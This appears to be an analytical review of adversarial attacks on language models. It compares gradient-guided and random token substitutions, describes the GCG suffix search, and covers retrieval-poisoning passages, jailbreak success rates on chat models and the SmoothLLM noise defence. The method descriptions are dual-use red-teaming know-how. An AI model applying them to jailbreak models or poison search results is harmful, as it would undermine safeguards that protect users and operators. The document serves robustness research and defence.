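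Chan and colleagues give no separate clean NLL for the other models, but the difference between the two conditions can be calculated without one. At 5% of tokens, it is between 0.53 and 0.65 for all six models. At 30%, it ranges from 1.19 for the larger Qwen model to 2.51 for the smallest GPT-2. It doesn't rise or fall steadily with size among the GPT-2 models, since it is 1.46 for Medium, 2.33 for Large and 2.05 for XL.

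These differences are too large to be due to chance. For the smallest GPT-2 at 5%, the standard deviation of the NLL across passages was 0.50 under attack and 0.58 in the control. With 300 passages, a difference of 0.57 is about 13 standard errors.

The ratios are much smaller than in Gan and colleagues' tests, where selected typos lowered accuracy by about nine times as many points as random ones. The two measures are not directly comparable, but a smaller ratio makes sense here because a random token removes a word altogether, while a random typo often leaves it readable. The positions of the selected typos also added to their effect.

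### How much the gradient adds

The attack uses a gradient to select candidate tokens, then checks them and picks the best. To choose the number of candidates, Chan and colleagues ran the attack on GPT-2 at 30% with between 1 and 100 candidates. The average NLL was 8.91 with one candidate and 11.65 with 100. Each additional candidate raised the NLL by 0.22 between one and five candidates, but by only 0.01 between 50 and 100.

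With a single candidate, the attack takes the gradient's first choice unless that would lower the NLL. The result is 8.91, which is 0.39 above the 8.52 for random tokens. With 50 candidates, the attack's result is 2.51 above that for random tokens. So the first choice accounts for about a sixth of the attack's advantage, and the rest appears only when the attack can compare several candidates. This split is rough because the attack may have rejected more edits when it had only one candidate, which would make the first choice look weaker than it is.

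The other five sixths can't be credited to the gradient alone or to the check alone, because the attack has both better candidates and more attempts than the existing control, which draws one random token and has to keep it. Separating the two effects would require a control that is missing here, in which a shortlist of 50 random tokens is checked by true loss in the same way.

Trying more tokens could by itself matter a lot. If the effects of random tokens at a position follow a bell curve, the best of 50 lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. At 30%, the attack raised GPT-2's NLL 1.55 times as much as single random tokens did. Assuming all positions are alike and independent, a random shortlist of 50 would match this if the standard deviation were $0.55/2.25$, or about a quarter, of the average effect. A spread of that size is plausible, since some random tokens must disturb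 a sentence more than others.

Su and colleagues ran this control on their retrievers. They built a 30-token passage for a retriever to return for as many queries as possible, changing one token at a time over 2,000 steps. At each step, they tried 150 candidate tokens at a randomly chosen position and kept the best. They took the candidates from the gradient ranking in one version and drew them at random in the other. The table shows the percentage of new queries from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, for which the passage appeared in the top 20 results.

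| Retriever | Random shortlist | Gradient shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 80.2 | 91.1 |
| Contriever-MS | 32.5 | 58.4 |
| ANCE | 31.0 | 65.7 |
| DPR (several datasets) | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| DPR (one dataset) | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The gradient helped most on the two retrievers of medium difficulty. On the easiest, checking random tokens reached 80.2%, and on the two hardest neither method achieved much. In another test, a random shortlist needed 900 candidates to do as well as a gradient shortlist of 30. The gradient therefore saves a lot of computation, but an attacker without gradients can get the same result by checking 30 times as many tokens.

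The saving isn't universal. *P(Yes)* (2026) used a similar search to help models with 9 and 27 billion parameters fill in the blanks in puzzles. Gradient-chosen moves beat random moves for some combinations of model and puzzle set and lost to them for others. They took 2.1 to 4.0 times as long as random moves.

Adding randomness can make the gradient more useful. The attack in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), which also targets search systems, averages the gradient over copies of the text with some tokens replaced at random. When the researchers removed parts of the attack one by one, this averaging was one of the two most important. It likely helps because the gradient at a single point may be accurate only very close to that point, while an average over several points describes the larger area where the replacement tokens lie.

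A misleading gradient, however, may only slow an attack down. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), researchers altered a sentiment classifier so that its gradients pointed to the first word of the text, regardless of which words were important. HotFlip's first replacement was typically wasted on that word. On the original classifier, one replacement changed the label of 31.7% of the texts. On the altered one, it took two replacements to change about the same share.

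### The surprise of the inserted tokens

The NLL rises more than with random tokens, as expected, because the attack searches for tokens that raise it. A more serious problem is that the score probably includes the inserted tokens themselves. Their low probability would raise the score even if the model predicted the rest of the text just as well.

Chan and colleagues' definition of NLL is ambiguous because it refers to an "output sequence", while the attack scores the edited passage. *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently* (Liu, 2026), an earlier study by one of the same researchers, defines NLL over the input tokens. The results also suggest that NLL includes the changed tokens. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have an NLL of $\ln(50{,}257)$, or 10.82. GPT-2 scored 11.03 under attack. If this score covered only the untouched Wikipedia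 words, GPT-2 would have predicted them worse than uniform guessing, which is hard to believe when 70% of the text was intact.

Suppose, then, that the inserted tokens count. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are new, the score is a weighted average:

$$\text{NLL} = \frac{k}{n}\,S_{\text{new}} + \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right) S_{\text{old}}$$

$S_{\text{new}}$ is the average surprise of the inserted tokens and $S_{\text{old}}$ that of the remaining ones. For tokens drawn uniformly at random, $S_{\text{new}}$ has a minimum that doesn't depend on what the model predicts:

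$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} \log\frac{1}{q_i} \;\geq\; \log V$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $q_i$ is the probability of token $i$. The two sides are equal only if all the probabilities are equal. If some tokens are more probable than others, the average surprise of a random token is higher. For GPT-2, random tokens therefore have an average surprise of at least 10.82, compared with 3.92 for the tokens they replace.

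With 30% of the tokens replaced, this alone raises the NLL by at least $0.3 \times 6.9$, or about 2.1, even if the model predicts every remaining word as well as before. That is 45% of the control's total increase of 4.60. With 5% replaced, the share is more than a third.

The same reasoning gives a rough test of the attack's advantage, which is 2.51 at 30%. If the remaining words were equally hard to predict in both conditions, the inserted tokens would have to account for all of it. Their average surprise would have to exceed that of random tokens by $2.51/0.3$, or 8.4, making them more than 4,000 times less probable. At 5%, they would have to be about 90,000 times less probable. Some rare tokens may be that improbable, but it seems more likely that the chosen tokens also made the remaining text harder to predict. Chan and colleagues could settle this by scoring only the tokens that neither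 condition changed.

The inserted tokens also complicate the shortlist test. A model like GPT-2 predicts each token from those before it, so the embedding at a position affects only the predictions for later positions. The gradient with respect to that embedding therefore doesn't reflect how unlikely the token itself is, and it is zero for the last token of a passage. The true NLL does include how unlikely the token is, so the check can raise the score just by picking the least plausible token on the list. This may explain part of the rise from 8.91 to 11.65.

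A random shortlist would offer the same opportunity, so the gradient may have a smaller advantage over it here than on retrievers. A retriever's score depends on the new token only through its embedding, and the gradient estimates that whole effect.

### The generated text

Output divergence is better evidence of the attack's effect, because the attack didn't optimise it. Gradient-chosen tokens produced a higher average divergence than random tokens for every model, but the differences were modest: 0.06 to 0.08 with 5% of tokens replaced and 0.03 to 0.07 with 30%. The differences may be smaller at 30% because random tokens already changed more than half of the output, which left less room for further change.

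Chan and colleagues do not say how they generated the outputs, so random sampling may account for part of the divergence. They report a divergence of exactly zero at an edit rate of 0%, which is consistent with greedy decoding or a fixed random seed, unless they set that value by definition instead of measuring it.

It is also unclear whether the model wrote a free continuation of each passage. Suppose it did, and that an edit either leaves the continuation unchanged or changes it, giving a divergence of 0.7. An average of 0.18 would then mean that about a quarter of the continuations changed, and the standard deviation between passages would be about 0.3. The reported standard deviation for random tokens is only 0.09. A spread that narrow would be more likely if the compared texts included the prompt, or if they consisted of the model's best guess for each successive word of the given passage.

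The comparison is fair under either reading because both conditions edited the same positions. But a divergence of 0.25 is then weak evidence of how much a written answer would change. The passages also come without questions, so there is no accuracy to compare.

### Hidden states and model size

For the smallest GPT-2 at 30%, Chan and colleagues also compared the model's internal states on clean and edited passages. Centred kernel alignment, which is high when two sets of states have the same pattern of similarities among their tokens, was lower for gradient-chosen tokens than for random ones. Intrinsic dimension, which estimates the number of independent directions in which the states vary, rose more with gradient-chosen tokens.

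These measures include the states at the edited positions, which differ simply because the tokens there differ. The measures support the claim that chosen tokens disturb the model more than random ones, but like the NLL, they do not separate the effect on the inserted tokens from the effect on their surroundings. For random tokens, Liu found that similarity fell most in the middle and later layers, around the sixth and seventh of GPT-2's 12, which suggests that the disturbance spreads as the model combines information from different positions.

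All six models are small and old by 2026 standards. The largest GPT-2 and the larger Qwen2.5 model each have only about 1.5 billion parameters. The gap went in the same direction in both model families, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one model. But this is weak evidence about the size of the gap in a current model, especially since the gap at 30% varied by a factor of two among these six.

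An attacker who can only type text may also be unable to give the model the chosen tokens, because the tokenizer may split the resulting string differently. The attack in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* discards any candidate whose tokens change when converted to text and back. Chan and colleagues describe no such check, so some of their replacements may work only when fed directly to the model as tokens.

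## Repeated random suffixes and gradient search on text classifiers

Chan and colleagues gave their random control only one try at each position. In *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) gave a random attack up to 1,280 tries per input. On half of their tasks, this used almost exactly as much computation as the gradient attack they also ran. They attacked classifiers, where success is easy to define because the label either changes or doesn't.

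### Ten tokens at the end of an email

Most experiments used Pythia, a family of open models that share training data and procedure but differ in size. Howe and colleagues replaced each model's last layer, which produces one logit per vocabulary entry, with a new layer that produces one logit per label, and then trained the model on the classification task. The resulting classifiers have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. Some experiments also used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with up to 14 billion parameters.

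The six main tasks each had two possible labels. Models had to decide whether an email was spam (Spam), whether a film review was positive (IMDB), which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful (Helpful) or more harmless (Harmless), whether two strings were equal (PasswordMatch), and which of two words was longer (WordLength). Before any attack, all the models scored above 85% on the other four tasks, but none reached 75% on Helpful or Harmless, where guessing would give about 50%.

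Both attacks put ten tokens between the text and the word "Answer:" at the end of the prompt. According to *Does robustness improve with scale?*, a post about the experiments, the advantage of a suffix is that it rarely changes the right answer, since a spam email with a few extra tokens is still spam. The prompts for PasswordMatch and WordLength also include an instruction to ignore anything after the second string or word.

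The labels are less certain to stay correct for Helpful and Harmless. The suffix comes at the end of the second conversation, so a nonsense string could make that conversation's last reply less helpful and change which conversation should be preferred. Howe and colleagues checked a random sample of attacked inputs by hand and assume that the labels stayed correct.

### The random attack

The random attack starts with an email that the classifier correctly labels as spam. It draws ten tokens from the whole vocabulary, each with equal probability, adds them to the email and runs the classifier. If the label is now "ham", the attack has succeeded and stops. Otherwise it discards all ten tokens and tries ten new ones, up to a limit of 1,280 attempts.

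The attack ignores the results of failed attempts when choosing the next suffix, even when an attempt almost flipped the label, but it needs only black-box access. Anyone who can submit emails to a filter and see the labels could run it, provided that the filter allows enough attempts and they can type text that produces the chosen tokens.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023. It also starts with ten arbitrary tokens, but then improves them one at a time. To turn spam into ham, it minimises the loss

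$$L = -\log p(\text{ham} \mid \text{email and suffix})$$

With two labels, the classifier switches to "ham" once that label's probability passes 50%, which is when $L$ falls below $\log 2$, or 0.693. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the classifier forwards and backwards once to get the gradient of $L$ at each of the ten suffix positions.
2. At each position, use the gradient to estimate how much every token in the vocabulary would change $L$, as HotFlip does, and list the 256 tokens with the largest estimated decrease.
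3. From these 2,560 possible replacements, draw 128 at random. Each one changes a single token of the current suffix.
4. Run the classifier on all 128 versions and keep the one with the lowest true loss as the start of the next round.

Chance therefore plays a large part in GCG too. Each round, GCG tries only 5% of the replacements on its lists, drawn without regard to rank.

Suppose the classifier gives an email a 2% probability of being ham. The loss is then 3.91, and the "spam" logit exceeds the "ham" logit by $\ln(0.98/0.02)$, or 3.89. To flip the label in ten rounds, the attack has to reduce this gap by an average of 0.39 per round. No single token has to flip the label by itself, whereas the random attack has to draw ten tokens at once that together flip it.

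Ten rounds can change at most ten tokens, and some rounds will replace a token that an earlier round already replaced. If each round is equally likely to change any position, about 3.5 of the ten original tokens remain on average.

### The arithmetic of repeated draws

Let $p$ be the share of all possible ten-token suffixes that flip the label of a given email. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent draws succeeds is

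$$P(n) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If one suffix in 1,000 flips the label, an attack that draws suffixes at random has a 50% chance of succeeding within 693 draws and a 95% chance within 3,000. Howe and colleagues' limit of 1,280 draws gives a 72% chance. Because the attack stops when it succeeds, it would use about 720 draws on average under that limit.

A tester who adds one random suffix to each email would therefore report that this classifier is 99.9% robust, while one who tries up to 3,000 suffixes per email and stops at the first error would report that it fails on 95% of emails. Neither tester uses a gradient, but the second is still running a search, because they check each result and keep the suffix that causes an error.

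A damaging suffix may exist even if a random attack fails to find one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token suffixes. If one in a billion flips the label, about $10^{38}$ do, but an attack that tries 1,280 random suffixes would find one only about once in 800,000 attempts.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) also uses one random suffix per prompt as its baseline on safety-trained models. On the HarmBench test set, the random suffix succeeded in 5.9% of cases on Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 49.4% for GCG. On the newer Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded in only 5.0%.

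A success rate for single draws is not enough to predict the rate for repeated ones, because inputs differ in how vulnerable they are. Imagine a test set in which 0.5% of single draws flip the label. If $p$ is 0.005 for every email, 1,280 draws succeed on 99.8% of them. If half the emails have $p = 0.01$ and no suffix works on the other half, the attack succeeds on 50%, and further draws add nothing. In general, with the average taken over the emails,

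$$\mathbb{E}\left[1 - (1-p)^n\right] \leq 1 - \left(1 - \mathbb{E}[p]\right)^n$$

so applying the formula to the average of $p$ gives an upper limit. To find out how close a classifier comes to this limit, a tester has to draw repeatedly for the same input.

### Both attacks at equal compute

For a model with $N$ parameters and an input of $D$ tokens, Howe and colleagues estimate that a forward pass takes about $2ND$ arithmetic operations and a backward pass about $4ND$. One random draw needs one forward pass. One GCG round needs a forward and a backward pass for the gradient and 128 forward passes for the candidates:

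$$2ND + 4ND + 128 \times 2ND = 262ND$$

That takes as much compute as 131 forward passes, and the gradient accounts for only three of them. The table shows the limit on each attack's search and the compute required, measured in forward passes.

| Tasks | GCG rounds | Cost of GCG | Maximum cost of random attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Spam, PasswordMatch | 10 | 1,310 | 1,280 |
| WordLength, Helpful, Harmless | 2 | 262 | 1,280 |

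The two attacks have nearly the same budget on the tasks in the first row, but on the others the random attack's budget is almost five times GCG's. Howe and colleagues chose these settings to keep the success rates away from 0% and 100%, where differences between models would disappear, so the settings also indicate how much effort each attack needed. On three tasks, GCG needed only two rounds to flip a useful share of the labels, while the random attack had up to 1,280 draws.

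Howe and colleagues report the random attack's success rates only in charts, and they describe GCG as much stronger. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about the experiments, one of the researchers called the random attack "really stupid" but said that it worked "surprisingly well for some models".

The results on WordLength, Helpful and Harmless are weaker evidence for the power of gradients than they may seem. Two rounds of GCG change at most two of the ten tokens, so at least eight are still the arbitrary ones it started with. Even the best models are wrong more than a quarter of the time on Helpful and Harmless, so many correct answers there probably have only a narrow lead, and almost any suffix might flip some of them. The success rate of GCG's starting suffix would show how much the search contributed.

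### Keeping what works

GCG has two advantages over the random attack. It uses gradients, and it builds on its best result so far. The comparison doesn't separate their effects, but a simple model gives an idea of how much the second could matter. Assume that each suffix token changes the lead of "spam" over "ham" by an amount that doesn't depend on the other tokens, and that these amounts are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s$.

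The change in the lead from a complete random suffix then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}\,s$, or about $3.16s$. The best of 1,280 draws is on average 3.3 standard deviations from the mean, so it reduces the lead by about $10.4s$.

An attacker can instead use the same 1,280 forward passes to choose the suffix one token at a time, trying 128 random tokens at each of the ten positions and keeping the best before moving to the next. The best of 128 lies 2.59 standard deviations from the mean, so the ten tokens together reduce the lead by $25.9s$. This is 2.5 times the reduction from sampling complete suffixes, and it still uses no gradient. Sampling complete suffixes would take around $10^{16}$ draws to match it.

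In this model, the best of 50,000 tokens at a position lies about 4.2 standard deviations from the mean, so the best possible suffix reduces the lead by about $42s$. Using a gradient could therefore improve on the token-by-token search by a factor of at most 1.6.

With $s = 0.2$, the best of 1,280 complete random suffixes reduces the email's lead of 3.89 by 2.1, while the token-by-token search reduces it by 5.2 and flips the label. Fewer than one random suffix in two billion would flip the label.

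The effects of real tokens depend on their neighbours, and a few tokens may be far stronger than expected under a bell curve. A random list of 128 tokens would usually miss those few, but a gradient could find them. In Su and colleagues' attacks on search systems, random candidates worked as well as gradient-chosen ones when there were 30 times as many of them. Running an attack that keeps its best suffix but tries random tokens would show how far this holds for Howe and colleagues' classifiers.

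### Larger classifiers

The largest Pythia classifier has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest. Ten rounds of GCG succeeded on almost 100% of film reviews against the smallest model and on less than 20% against the largest. Larger models also generally resisted the random attack better across the tasks.

But size does not reliably protect a classifier. On Spam, GCG succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 123.7 million. On WordLength, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Howe and colleagues trained several copies of each model with different random seeds, and the results varied widely between copies of the same size.

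Some of the benefit of size on film reviews may come from larger models being better at the task. The attack success rate doesn't correct for how confident a model was before the attack. If a larger model's logits are further apart, the attack has to shift them more to change the classification, even if each token shifts them just as much as in a smaller model. The charts compare models by size without accounting for this initial gap, so they can't distinguish a model that starts with a wider gap from one that is less affected by nonsense at the end of a review.

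The success rate of under 20% also depends on stopping after ten rounds. With more rounds, GCG's success rate approached 100% across the tasks. Extra rounds take little compute compared with training the model. Training a Pythia model on 300 billion tokens takes $6N$ operations per token, or $1.8 \times 10^{12}\,N$ in total. For an input of 1,000 tokens, ten GCG rounds take $2.6 \times 10^6\,N$ operations, about 1.5 millionths of that. The share is the same for every Pythia model because both amounts grow in proportion to $N$. The largest model takes 1,500 times as much compute as the smallest, both to attack and to train.

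### The return on more attempts

The effect of extra computation was much more regular than the effect of size. Howe and colleagues express the attack success rate $\rho$ as odds, $\rho/(1-\rho)$, and relate these to the attacker's computation $\kappa$ by

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^b\,\kappa^a$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting a straight line to the results on logarithmic scales. Doubling the computation multiplies the odds of success by $2^a$. A success rate of 15% corresponds to odds of 0.18. Going from 10 rounds to 128 would raise that rate to 69% if $a$ were 1, but only to 39% if $a$ were 0.5. Both values of $a$ are made up, but they show why the slope $a$ matters as much as the success rate at any one budget.

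On most tasks, GCG's slope was lower for larger Pythia models, so an attacker gained less from each doubling, but size hardly affected the slope on PasswordMatch and WordLength. The random attack's slope was also lower for larger models on five of the six tasks. On WordLength it was higher, so repeated draws helped the attacker more against larger models.

The slope of the random attack can also show whether some inputs are much easier to attack than others. If $p$ were the same for every input, the odds after $n$ draws would be about $e^{np} - 1$. These odds grow in proportion to $n$ at first and faster later, so the slope would never be below 1. A lower slope would have to come from a mix of easy and hard inputs, where the easy ones flip early and the remaining draws are used on the hard ones.

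For Qwen2.5, GCG's slope was lower for larger models on Spam. On Harmless, larger models looked harder to attack in the charts, but the fitted slopes rose with size, and Howe and colleagues warn that such fits can be deceptive. They also ran BEAST, an attack that builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time. In both model families, extra computation helped BEAST more against larger models than smaller ones on Spam, but less on Harmless. Whether a larger model is harder to attack thus depends on the attack as well as the task.

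### Training on random suffixes

If random draws can find damaging suffixes, training a classifier on those suffixes might protect it. Howe and colleagues compared this with training on GCG suffixes. In each round, they attacked some of the training texts, added the attacked texts to a growing pool and trained the classifier on a mixture of clean and attacked texts.

Before the Pythia spam classifiers were trained on GCG suffixes, GCG could fool all but one of them more than half the time. After five rounds of training, its success rate was below 10% for all of them and at most 1% for the three largest. In another comparison, training that used less than 2% of the original pretraining compute cut GCG's success rate from 95% to 2%.

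Training on random suffixes gave only weak protection against GCG. Across two tasks, the attack's success rate fell below 50% for only one model. Goodfellow and colleagues found similarly weak protection from training on random pixel changes, as did Ebrahimi and colleagues with random character changes.

Howe and colleagues leave open whether random suffixes are the wrong kind of training example or just too weak. Comparing the computation used doesn't answer the question. At the start of training, they gave the random attack 1,024 draws and GCG eight iterations, which took about the same amount of computation. By the end, the random attack had 2,048 draws and GCG had 64 iterations, so GCG used four times as much computation. But the smallest models got up to 250 rounds of training on random suffixes, compared with 60 on GCG suffixes.

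A more likely reason is that the two attacks return different kinds of suffix when they fail. A failed random attack returns its last draw, a random suffix that the classifier already handles correctly. As the classifier improves, these suffixes make up a growing share of its new training examples. A failed GCG attack returns a suffix that the search has pushed towards the wrong label, so the classifier can still learn from it.

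Smaller models gained more from random suffixes than larger ones did. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models recognise attacks by simple signs, such as unexpected tokens at the end, which they can learn from any random suffix. A related test of models trained against GCG suffixes supports this. It placed the ten attack tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end. The larger models became steadily more robust to this attack during training, but some of the smaller ones stopped improving, and the smallest film-review classifier got worse. The small models had apparently learned partly to detect attacks by their position at the end of the text.

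Even effective adversarial training doesn't give the defender the advantage. On film reviews, ten times as much adversarial training raised the compute needed for a successful GCG attack by less than a factor of ten. On spam, training compute and attack compute rose at about the same rate for the smaller models. The attacker also needs far less compute in absolute terms, because a defender has to train against attacks on many inputs, while an attacker needs to succeed on only one.

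## Random changes applied to optimised prompts

A suffix that GCG has built over hundreds of rounds can stop working when a few of its characters change at random. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) documented this fragility and based a defence on it. The paper studied Vicuna-13B and Llama2-7B, two open chat models that normally refuse harmful requests. GCG's suffixes made Vicuna comply with 98% of such requests and Llama2 with about half.

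### Inserted, swapped and patched characters

The experiments used three kinds of noise, each affecting a share $q$ of the characters. Insertion picks characters at random and adds a random character after each of them. Swapping replaces randomly picked characters with random ones. Patching replaces one unbroken run of characters.

At nearly every noise level from 5% to 20%, the attack's success rate fell by at least half. Robey and colleagues also report that it fell below 1% at 10% noise, but they attribute this to insertions and patches in one part of the paper and to swaps in another. Their appendix suggests that these figures come from the finished defence, which takes a vote over several noisy copies of the prompt, so they probably overstate the effect of noise on a single copy.

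Another of their tests gives a better estimate. They made two noisy copies of each prompt, with 10% noise across both the request and the suffix, and counted the attack as successful only if it worked on both. Let $p$ be the chance that the attack works on one noisy copy of a given prompt. It then works on both with probability $p^2$. Averaged over prompts,

$$\mathbb{E}[p^2] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}[p] \;\leq\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}$$

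so the rate for two copies sets a lower and an upper limit on the rate for one. The last column of the table gives these limits. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Model | Noise | No noise | Both of two copies | One copy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | insertions | 98.0 | 19.1 | 19 to 44 |
| Vicuna | swaps | 98.0 | 13.9 | 14 to 37 |
| Vicuna | patch | 98.0 | 39.8 | 40 to 63 |
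| Llama2 | insertions | 52.0 | 2.8 | 3 to 17 |
| Llama2 | swaps | 52.0 | 3.1 | 3 to 18 |
| Llama2 | patch | 52.0 | 11.0 | 11 to 33 |

Insertions and swaps at 10% therefore remove most of the effect, but not nearly all of it. The real success rates may be somewhat lower, because the scoring counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Under heavy noise, the models sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and these replies counted too. Robey includes the same two-copy test in a doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024).

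Patches do less damage largely because they often miss the suffix. The prompts for Vicuna averaged 179 characters, of which the last 106 were the suffix. A 10% patch covers 17 characters and can start at 163 positions, 57 of which place it entirely within the request. About a third of patches therefore leave the suffix intact, while 17 scattered swaps almost never do.

### The same noise on ordinary prompts

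Noise also lowers accuracy on ordinary questions. Robey and colleagues tested the defence on PIQA, which asks for the more sensible of two ways to do a physical task, and on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options. The table shows accuracy in per cent with 5% of the characters swapped.

| Model | Test | Guessing | No noise | Two copies | Twenty copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | PIQA | 50 | 76.7 | 55.1 | 64.3 |
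| Vicuna | PIQA | 50 | 77.4 | 58.8 | 66.1 |
| Llama2 | OpenBookQA | 25 | 33.8 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Vicuna | OpenBookQA | 25 | 33.1 | 23.0 | 23.2 |

If ties are broken at random, a vote between two copies is no more accurate than a single copy, so the two-copy column approximates the effect of noise alone. In that column, Llama2 lost about four fifths of its advantage over guessing on PIQA and all of it on OpenBookQA. Robey and colleagues describe the OpenBookQA scores as particularly close to the clean ones, but the models' clean scores were only eight or nine points above guessing.

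These results alone would not show that optimised strings are unusually fragile.

Attack prompts written in ordinary prose survive random noise better than GCG's strings, though the margin depends on the model. PAIR produces such prompts by having a second language model reword a harmful request until the target complies. With 5% noise and a vote over ten noisy copies of each prompt, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 58% to 1%, while PAIR's fell from 82% to 47%. On GPT-3.5, GCG's fell from 34% to 1% and PAIR's from 76% to 12%.

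### Which tokens carry the effect

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG to build entire 20-token prompts that each make a model write one exact sentence. Most of the target sentences were harmless, such as the openings of Wikipedia articles. One prompt made LLaMA2-7B write a sentence about Hennepin Avenue, a street in Minneapolis. That prompt contained "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota" among scraps of markup.

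Randomly removing or replacing a single token broke over 70% of the successful prompts, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Rearranging at least four tokens broke over 95%. Deleting all the punctuation broke 97%, but this usually removes several tokens at once, so it doesn't show that punctuation matters more than other tokens.

The results for single tokens help explain why character noise is so effective. A 20-token suffix of 106 characters has about five characters per token. If 10% of the characters change, a five-character token has a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of staying intact, so about eight of the 20 tokens change. Some of Robey and colleagues' attacks still worked after such changes because the model only had to comply, not reproduce an exact sentence.

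Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined what the individual tokens do. For Pythia-6.9B, they built 208 ten-token prompts, each of which produced the same continuation as a natural prompt. They first deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. They could remove at least one token from 73.2% of the prompts, and these lost 2.6 tokens on average. About a fifth of all tokens were therefore unnecessary, which fits the share of prompts that still worked after a random deletion in Cherepanova and Zou's test. Some tokens are probably there only because the search has to fill a fixed number of positions.

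In the shortened prompts, researchers replaced each token in turn with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in Pythia's training text. An average of 303 replacements per token, or 3%, left the continuation unchanged, but for half the tokens, 15 or fewer did. Some tokens were fillers, which the prompt needed but which many unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with few substitutes, mostly of related meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

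The last token was almost impossible to delete or replace. It usually formed a natural pair with the first word of the continuation, while most other neighbouring pairs in these prompts never occurred in the training text. The last token comes right before the output, so it has an especially direct influence on how the output begins.

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found that one token had far more influence than the rest in natural prompts as well as optimised ones, and it was often punctuation at the end. They removed each token in turn and measured the change in the model's output probabilities using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two prompts give every output the same probability. Removing the full stop from the story opening "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." gave a divergence of 14.8.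 Removing the final full stop from an optimised prompt with a similar effect to that opening gave 16.2.

Heavy reliance on one token therefore can't by itself explain why optimised prompts are more fragile. An earlier study by the same three researchers and others, *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023), found a difference in the remaining tokens. When the researchers replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown word, the output probabilities generally changed more for optimised prompts than for natural ones. This contradicted their expectation that the strange-looking tokens would be mostly irrelevant.

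However, optimised prompts are not more sensitive to every kind of random change. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of 100 pairs of prompts, the natural prompt changed more than its optimised counterpart in almost every pair for the Pythia models, but in only about 25 pairs for Mistral-7B. Natural language depends on word order for its meaning, while a collection of loosely related keywords may not.

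### How selection makes a string fragile

A gradient search keeps a token because of its effect in a specific position among specific neighbouring tokens, whereas a random replacement is chosen without regard to its effect. In the simple model of a ten-token spam suffix, each selected token reduced the lead of "spam" over "ham" by about 0.52, while random tokens had an average effect of zero with a standard deviation of 0.2.

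The "spam" label initially leads by 3.89. Ten selected tokens reverse this and put the other label ahead by 1.3. Replacing one of them with a random token moves the result back toward "spam" by 0.52 on average, so three replacements are enough to restore the "spam" label. If the ten tokens had been chosen at random, replacing three of them would typically change the lead by only about 0.5 in either direction, far too little to change the label. A search that stops as soon as it succeeds leaves an even smaller margin.

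The same reasoning suggests that an ordinary prompt is fragile when the correct answer depends on a small part of it, as a maths problem can depend on a single digit. A long film review is less fragile because it contains many signs of the writer's opinion, so losing three words rarely matters.

### Internal states for optimised and natural prompts

Optimised prompts are about as hard for a language model to predict as random text. Cherepanova and Zou measured an average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 11.7 per token for their prompts on LLaMA2-7B, compared with 11.6 for random tokens and 4.1 for natural prompts. (They label these values perplexity, but the values only make sense on the logarithmic scale of NLL.) The optimised prompts were slightly more regular than random strings. The uncertainty about each token, given the one before it, was 13.08, compared with 13.35 for random strings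 and 12.06 for natural prompts.

They also mapped the model's last internal state at the final token of each prompt in two dimensions, and optimised, natural and random prompts formed separate clusters. Such maps can exaggerate gaps, but the 2025 study by Melamed and colleagues supports part of the result with a different method. They trained simple linear classifiers to tell optimised from natural prompts using a few values from the internal state. The classifiers were highly accurate for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters.

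Classifiers of the same kind could barely tell natural prompts from random ones, although random prompts had their own cluster on Cherepanova and Zou's map. The two studies used different models and different ways of reading the states, which may explain the disagreement. Because of this disagreement, it is unclear how far the classifiers detect something specific to optimisation.

If the values that distinguish optimised prompts from natural ones also made the optimised prompts work, removing those values should disable them. Melamed and colleagues set the values to zero and compared the ten most probable next tokens before and after. In most layers, these tokens changed about as much for optimised prompts as for natural ones. So although these values are useful for detecting optimised prompts, they don't explain why the prompts are fragile.

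The researchers also converted the internal state at each layer into predictions for the next token. In instruction-tuned models, the predictions for an optimised prompt and its natural counterpart were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. The selection of prompts partly explains the final agreement, because the study kept only optimised prompts whose outputs resembled those of the natural ones. The divergence in the middle is more informative, since it shows that the model can produce nearly the same output through different intermediate states.

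### Smoothing as a defence

SmoothLLM turns fragility into a defence in four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the incoming prompt and add random character noise to each, without trying to locate a suffix.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Check whether each response complies with a harmful request.
4. If more than half comply, return one of those responses at random. Otherwise return one of the others.

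When the defence randomly swapped characters in more than six copies of each prompt, the success rate of GCG fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama2. The defence needs no retraining and no access to the model's weights.

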